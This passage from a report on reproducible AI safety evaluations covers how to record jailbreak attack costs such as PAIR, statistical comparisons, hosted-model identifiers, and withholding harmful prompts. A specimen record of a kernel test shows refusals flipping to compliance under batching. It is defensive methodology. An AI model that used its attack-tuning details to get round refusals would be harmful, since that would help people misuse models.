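| Separate searches, rounds and retries | Rearranging the attempts reversed one ranking | Log the start and end of each search |
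| Calls to the target and to other models | An attack can call the target rarely but use other models heavily | Keep a separate count for each model |
| Operations | They allow comparisons between laboratories with different GPUs | Calculate them from model sizes and token counts, and state whether they include the judge |
| Running time and GPU | An H100 can be 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as an A100 | Time each request, including waiting |
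| Stopping rule | A time limit favours laboratories with faster GPUs | State the limit and count the searches that reached it |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Leaving them out understates the attack's cost | Keep every log, including those from development |
| Distinct replies per request | A fixed prompt at temperature zero may produce one attempt repeated many times | Divide the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts |

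Some researchers already report several of these figures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that PAIR uses an average of 34 seconds, 366 MB of ordinary computer memory and about $0.03 in fees for hosted models to find a successful prompt. It also lists the average numbers of calls to the target model and tokens alongside each attack's success rate. Token counts stay useful longer than prices because anyone can multiply them by current prices.

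An average time can mislead if it covers only successful searches. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests after an average of 34 seconds, and fails on the other 50 after 90 seconds each. The total is 6,200 seconds, or 124 seconds per success. Reporting the failed searches as well lets readers calculate both numbers.

### The results

The most useful record is a file with one line for each prompt and run, containing the reply, its label and the judge's full output. Anyone can use it to calculate the rate, churn and shift, or to relabel the replies with a better judge. The report should also say how many times the laboratory repeated the test and whether the repeats used new seeds, because five identical greedy runs provide no more evidence about a rate than one.

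Confidence intervals are necessary but not always sufficient. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 might not be better, because its interval would overlap the first one's.

But overlapping intervals don't prove that a difference is due to chance. Suppose the models answer 830 and 870 of the same 1,000 questions correctly, which gives slightly overlapping intervals of 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. If the better model correctly answered 50 questions that the other missed, and missed 10 that the other answered correctly, the exact McNemar test would give a probability of less than one in a million for a split that uneven. Readers need the counts of 50 and 10 to do this test, so a comparison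 should always include the two-by-two table of matching and differing labels.

### What existing guidance covers

Conference checklists focus on computing resources. The 2025 NeurIPS checklist covered the processor type, memory and running time for each experiment, and whether the whole project used more computing than the reported runs. The checklist from the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme included computing infrastructure, software dependencies and the number of runs. Neither had a separate item for number format, batch size or inference engine, although authors could report them under broader headings.

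Guidance written for evaluators is more specific about the model and judge. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft voluntary guidance that the US standards agency released for comment in January 2026. The draft has sections on running tests and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and represents ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

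The International Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the test code version and all relevant settings, including prompt templates and scoring rules, and to keep complete logs for both the tested model and the judge. It warns that batching can change replies at temperature zero and that quantization, engine bugs or a faulty template can make a model perform worse. But it covers hardware and precision only through a general request for "any known serving details", with no separate fields for the GPU, driver or batch size. Refusal tests and attacks are outside the scope of its guidance, and it does not say which items evaluators with limited resources should prioritise.

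Two software projects implement such advice in machine-readable files. Every Eval Ever combines a shared format, or schema, with a public database of results from many sources. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log as it runs. The table is based on Batzner and colleagues' description of both.

| | Every Eval Ever, version 0.2.2 | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Required, with optional provider or inference engine | Model name, sometimes with the more exact name that the provider returned |
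| Test program | Name and version required | Package versions |
| Generation settings | Optional | Stored |
| Judge | Optional model and instructions | Model and instructions if the scorer supplies them |
| Date of the test | Optional | Start time |
| Each prompt and reply | Optional companion file | Stored in the samples section |
| GPU, driver and number format | No dedicated top-level fields | Not among the listed contents |

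The schema has few required fields so that contributors can add old results with missing details. This makes the database larger, but a valid record may lack the details needed to repeat the test. For example, the schema requires the record's creation date but not the date of the test, which matters more for a hosted model. Contributors can put hardware and precision in a section for additional details, where laboratories may describe them differently.

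If Inspect runs on one computer and sends requests to a model on another, the package versions in its log will probably be those on the first computer. The experimenter would still need to save the inference engine's version and start-up log from the second.

The Every Eval Ever database also gives some idea how often evaluators publish these details. For each field, Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each of 31 source formats supplied it, then averaged the 31 rates. The average was 100% for the model's name, 27% for the platform that ran it, and 23% each for temperature and maximum reply length. Of the individual results, 98% had no known platform.

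These percentages describe database entries, not the papers themselves. Whoever entered a result may have missed a setting that the paper reported, and a laboratory that ran a test on its own machine might have named an inference engine instead of a platform. Still, an average of 23% for temperature suggests that other researchers receive many published scores without one of the most basic settings.

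Batzner and colleagues also showed why individual replies are worth keeping. They reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of evaluations, and compared each answer with the official record. On one test, the official replies from the Pythia model family were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored slightly above zero. On another, the two runs had selected different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. From the overall scores alone, both problems could have looked like differences in the model's ability.

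### Hosted models

An outside laboratory usually can't find out which GPUs, kernels or number formats a company uses to run a hosted model. It should therefore record what it can see:

- the provider and platform, since the same model may run on different systems at each
- the exact model identifier in the response, which may be more specific than the name in the request
- the date and time of every request
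- all settings, including any safeguards that the laboratory turned off
- any request number or system fingerprint that the provider returns
- the complete reply

A provider may point a general name such as "gpt-4o-mini" to a newer version, so the name alone may not identify the model. In an example from Batzner and colleagues, the response contained the more specific name "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". A dated name still doesn't identify the hardware or the serving software, where Anthropic's token-selection fault arose.

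A system fingerprint can reveal some changes to the provider's systems, but replies may differ even when the fingerprint stays the same. If it changes during a test, the laboratory should analyse the replies from before and after the change separately.

The laboratory can also look for changes itself by sending a small set of control prompts at the start and end of the test. Prompts that the model refused in several earlier runs are a good choice, because ordinary rounding seldom changes a confident refusal. If a fault made the model comply with 5% of such prompts, a set of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of revealing at least one change. A single change would not prove a fault, but it would be a reason to repeat the prompt and examine the logs.

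The International Network recommends checking early results against scores from the developer or other evaluators and investigating large differences. This should catch a badly configured model but could miss a subtler fault, as Anthropic's own checks did.

Saved replies are especially important for hosted models because the provider may change or withdraw a model. After that, nobody can repeat the test, but another laboratory can still check the labels against the saved replies.

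### Withholding harmful material

A complete public record of a safety test could contain dangerous instructions and the prompts that produce them. ISED recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer. The public version should leave out anything that would help someone misuse a model. The developer may need the successful prompts to fix the problem.

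Kadadekar similarly releases counts, hashes, settings and analysis scripts, but withholds harmful prompts and replies unless a controlled review requires them. The two-by-two table of labels is also safe to publish, and it is enough to calculate churn, shift and the exact McNemar test, but not to check whether the judge was right.

A file that lists prompt hashes beside labels would reveal which requests had worked, because anyone with a copy of AdvBench can hash each of its requests and look for matches. Adding a secret random string to each prompt before hashing prevents this, and the laboratory can share the string with reviewers. A hash of a reply can confirm only an exact match, because two replies that differ by one word have unrelated hashes.

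Some of the details that make an attack result reproducible also make the attack easier to reuse, including the default settings and prompt formats that made a large difference to Fang and colleagues' rebuilt attacks. A public report can omit those details and still give the number of steps, candidates, calls and operations, so that readers can judge whether a comparison was fair. A laboratory that wants to repeat the attack will then need controlled access to the code.

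ISED also recommends keeping part of a test set private, because developers may train later models on published questions. This protects future tests but makes the current one harder to repeat. An independent body given the private questions can check the result without publishing them.

### A specimen record

The table below applies these fields to Kadadekar's kernel test, which reran 55 cases with ordinary and batch-invariant kernels. Triton is a programming language and compiler for GPU kernels.

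| Field | Recorded | Missing from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Paper dated May 25, 2026 | Date of the test |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3 | Number of GPUs, parallel layout and any sharing |
| Software | vLLM 0.19.1, PyTorch 2.10.0, Triton 3.6.0 | Driver, CUDA version, attention implementation, and lock file or container |
| Models and cases | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (10), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (19), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (26) | Revisions and file hashes |
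| Precision | FP16 weights | Precision of the key-value cache and TF32 setting |
| Serving | 46 cases sent as simultaneous requests and 9 as a single list of prompts | Batch size for each case, scheduler settings and caching |
| Batch-invariant mode | Off in one run, on in the other | Nothing |
| Prompt | Earlier cases whose labels had changed | Chat template, system prompt and any inserted date |
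| Generation | Temperature 0, with a maximum total length of 2,048 tokens | Separate limit on the reply |
| Judge | Labels compared between conditions | Scoring program and version, and any human check of the 22 flips |
| Results with ordinary kernels | 22 label flips and 25 changed texts | Number of flips in each direction |
| Results with batch-invariant kernels | No label flips or changed texts | Nothing |
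| Repeats and failures | One run in each mode, 110 records and no errors | Exact repeats within each mode |

The churn with ordinary kernels was 40% among these preselected cases, but readers can't calculate the shift because the paper doesn't report how many labels moved towards compliance.

The description also omits the baseline batch size for each flip. Kadadekar defines a case as one prompt under two or more serving conditions, so each record probably compares a prompt alone with the same prompt in a batch. A second laboratory would have to guess the baseline, and a different comparison, such as between batches of 2 and 32, might produce different flips.

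Most of the missing details don't weaken the main finding. Both runs used the same models, prompts and H100 system, so an unreported driver version or chat template can't easily explain why the changes disappeared with batch-invariant kernels. Those details matter much more to someone trying to reproduce the same 22 flips. Even the recorded number format is easy to overlook, because the developers released all three models in BF16 and vLLM uses the released format by default. A laboratory that accepted the default would round more coarsely than the original test did.

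Some of the missing information may still exist, because Kadadekar kept the run metadata and vLLM's start-up logs, and the release package includes a record of how the engine started. Start-up logs often list the attention implementation and cache format, and neither would reveal a harmful prompt. Adding the batch sizes, the scoring program and the number of flips in each direction would take only a few more lines.
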